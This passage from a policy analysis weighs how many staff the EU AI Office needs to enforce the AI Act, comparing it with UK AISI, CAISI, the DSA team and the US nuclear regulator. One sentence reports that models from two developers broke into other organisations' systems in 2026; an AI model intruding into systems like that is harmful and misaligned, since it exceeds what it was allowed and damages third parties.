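
In this plan, investigations affect total staff more than model tests do. Even in the last row, testing and incidents take only about 52 of the 165 people. The Commission could reasonably manage with half the staff Pour Demain recommends if it expected to run a few investigations at a time, but not if it wanted to pursue most of the large developers at once.

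How many investigations to run is partly a political choice. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI suggested cyber risks as a possible starting point. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Dagens PS that the Commission must not spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. In November the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected her as one of its two co-chairs (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), which gives her a formal channel for that view. Covering the full range of risks requires either more staff or less work on each risk.

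### The open letter and the political criticism

Shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, SaferAI and other groups wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Executive Vice-President Virkkunen. They asked the Commission to use the powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the law's credibility depended on imposing penalties where appropriate. Soares quotes the letter but doesn't mention a staffing target.

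AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech website, reported in September that eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts had signed an open letter asking for 160 staff by 2030. This may be the same letter. The number and year match those in Pour Demain's report, so the signatories very probably took them from there.

Dagens PS reports that the work will probably require more than 150 people, but doesn't make clear whose estimate this is. The sentence before it attributes the figure of 35 current staff to an AI researcher called Théophile Touzet. The Swedish site probably got the first name wrong, since Soares quotes Chloé Touzet for the same figure and The Next Web also calls her Chloé. "Over 150" is most likely 160, rounded. The three reports therefore seem to give the same estimate, with no second calculation to confirm it.

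Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, had earlier proposed a higher target. In December 2024, his *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) called for more than 200 staff in the AI Safety and the Regulation and Compliance units by the end of 2025. Seven months after that deadline, the units had 72. Voss based his number on Virkkunen's promise of 200 staff to enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), so it reflects the priority he wanted the AI Act to have and is little guide to the workload.

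Voss also wrote that only about 30 of the Office's 85 staff at the time worked on implementing the Act. If his count is comparable with the July 2026 figure of 72, the number has more than doubled in 19 months. At that pace, the two units would reach 160 around the end of 2029. If growth doesn't slow and everyone in both units counts towards the target, it is less ambitious than it sounds.

Voss criticised the Commission again in autumn 2026, after the Hugging Face hack. According to Uuk, he said on a Politico podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology. Hiring more staff would not necessarily fix those methods. Uuk's newsletter also summarises a *New York Times* article, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement.

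### Comparisons with other public bodies

The table below divides each body's staff by the number of firms or sites it deals with. For AI, it assumes eight large developers, as in the workload estimates above. For the DSA, it assumes about 25 supervised services.

| Body | Staff | What the number counts | Firms or sites | Staff for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, for SB 53 | 10 | Authorised positions, 2026–27 | 8 developers | 1 |
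| EU AI Safety unit | 38 | People in post, July 2026 | 8 developers | 5 |
| Pour Demain's target for the EU | 160 | Recommended staff by 2030 | 8 developers | 20 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About 80 at most | Derived from the UK institute's staff | 8 developers | 10 at most |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 | People employed, August 2025 | 8 developers | 31 |
| Commission's DSA team | 202 | Full-time equivalents planned for the end of 2025 | About 25 services | 8 |
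| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,900 | Full-time equivalents requested for 2025 | 94 power reactors | 31 |

The EU figures depend heavily on which firms one counts. A staff of 160 would mean about five people for each of the 30 or so companies that received the AI Office's first requests. The AI Safety unit now has the same ratio for the eight largest companies.

About 90 of the UK institute's 250 employees were technical staff, according to Transformer. With the same share, an EU team of 160 would have about 58. The institute has priority in the British government on frontier AI but no power to demand documents or impose fines, so it needs few litigators. It also does much research that a regulator would not have to do. Its size is therefore a poor guide to how many people an enforcement authority needs, though it is useful for judging what good testing requires.

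The British institute's budget is roughly $60 million to $80 million a year. The lower figure comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which puts the institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's. The higher figure comes from Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), which puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. The two outlets may have used different years or exchange rates. Neither separates computing from salaries, although the institute promises plenty of computing in its job notices.

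CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by November 2026. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI has 80 people or fewer if the British figure of 250 is still about right. Neither body can sanction companies, and neither has to process a filing from every developer by a fixed date.

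The DSA team is a closer comparison because the same Commission uses similar powers to supervise large technology companies. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) counted 19 enforcement actions under the DSA between May and autumn 2025, most of them to protect minors. Four were formal proceedings against pornography sites. That is roughly one action for every ten staff in about half a year, though many of them will have worked on other things.

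Much of what the DSA team examines, such as a site's age checks or advertising, is visible to anyone with an account. An official needs no scientific training to see that a pornography site lets children in. The AI Office needs rarer skills, such as virology, so 200 people with the DSA team's mix of professions would be of limited use to it. The two teams could still share some work. According to Uuk, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface recommends that they connect their risk assessments now that ChatGPT falls under both the DSA and the AI Act.

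The nuclear regulator has about 31 staff for each power reactor, though many work on fuel, waste or medical uses of radioactive material. It must license a reactor before the operator can run it, and it stations inspectors at the plants. A supervisor that had to approve every frontier model in the same way would need far more than 160 people, but current AI laws do not require such approval.

### The case for a small supervisor

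Only a few companies develop frontier models. The AI Safety unit has almost five people for each of the eight large developers, while a bank or food regulator may oversee thousands of firms. The developers also write similar documents, so an official who has studied one safety framework will read the next one faster. Even Touzet, who considers the Office short of staff, wants it to focus on a small number of providers.

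A supervisor's workload depends more on the number of models and incidents than on the number of companies. In the hypothetical plan, the supervisor needs another 19 officials if the eight developers release twice as many models, but only two more to cover 30 additional providers of less capable models.

Most of these companies also cooperate. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice and are implementing it. Early in 2026, Matthieu Delescluse, the head of the AI Safety unit, said his unit was already talking to most providers of the most advanced models, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. When companies provide documents voluntarily, officials can save the time they would spend on formal demands and disputes.

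OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code before models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. A signature is therefore not enough, and someone still has to check whether a signatory's safeguards work. Signatories also give the Office more to read, because they send it their frameworks and model reports. Meta has not signed the code, and X signed only the safety and security chapter, as Soares reports.

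Supporters of a small office can also point out that fines and publicity affect companies that no official has examined. The DSA offers some evidence. Its main duties for very large platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, then against other companies including TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Christoph writes that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw these proceedings, although none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office likewise sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers, as Mondaq noted, without waiting for more staff.

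A few well-chosen cases may do more than a review of every document, but a small office still has to pick the right company and win. The team that brought the early DSA cases was larger and, as Christoph notes, had years of experience enforcing competition law. When the Commission announced an 890 million euro fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Under that kind of pressure, the Commission will probably want very solid evidence before it fines an American AI developer, and gathering it takes more people per case.

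The last argument for a small supervisor is that a large one would cost more and act more slowly. Large offices need more managers, more meetings and more signatures on each decision. They may also ask companies for documents simply because they have staff to read them. The extra money would come from a limited EU budget that also pays for AI research and adoption.

Even at 30 million euros a year, the cost is tiny compared with the maximum fine for a company like Alphabet, which Christoph puts at more than 9 billion euros. A slow AI Office doesn't delay new models, since developers need no approval to release them. Companies can suffer more from an office that is too small to publish its guidance on time. In late 2024, when the Commission had about 30 people working on the AI Act, companies had been waiting months for the template they were to use to describe their training data, according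 to Voss. A staff of 160 might still be slow, as his later criticism of the Commission's working methods suggests.

### What a headcount leaves out

CAISI shows that a technically strong office can achieve little without authority. Transformer describes its staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the US government restricted the model's export, but the test results seem to have had little influence on that decision. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. It had also removed a director in April after four days, and his replacement resigned within months.

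The UK institute has much better connections in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from CAISI. The UK institute's larger staff probably helped, but so did its freedom to work closely with developers and publish the results.

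The law can also limit what additional staff can do. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could act on the Hugging Face hack, according to the *New York Times* article that Uuk summarises. A hundred more officials could have investigated the hack faster, but they would have faced the same legal uncertainty.

One senior specialist can be the bottleneck in a testing team. Suppose each biological evaluation takes 60 hours of an experienced evaluator's time to design the test and interpret the result. One such person can handle about 28 evaluations a year, enough for 24 models but not for 48. Ten junior colleagues could run the tests faster, but the team would still need a second experienced evaluator to design and interpret them. The AI Office has already had a similar problem with leadership, since its AI Safety unit had no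 permanent head for its first year and a half.

A supervisor needs fewer specialists at one time if it gets access to models earlier. Two specialists can complete the 240 hours of tests assumed for one risk area in three weeks. If the developer gives access only one week before release, the supervisor needs six. Testing all four risk areas at once would then take 24 specialists instead of eight. Longer access could therefore let the supervisor employ far fewer specialists, or let its existing staff test more thoroughly.

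A headcount also omits outside contractors. The AI Safety unit's 38 staff do not include anyone employed by the contractors on the Commission's 9 million euro tender for model tests. That amount would pay for about 30 contract agents for three years at the Commission's average cost.

Computing is just as easy to overlook. Ten contract agents cost the Commission about a million euros a year. If its evaluators are waiting for computing time, that money may be better spent on computing, even though hiring the agents would bring the Office closer to the target of 160 staff.
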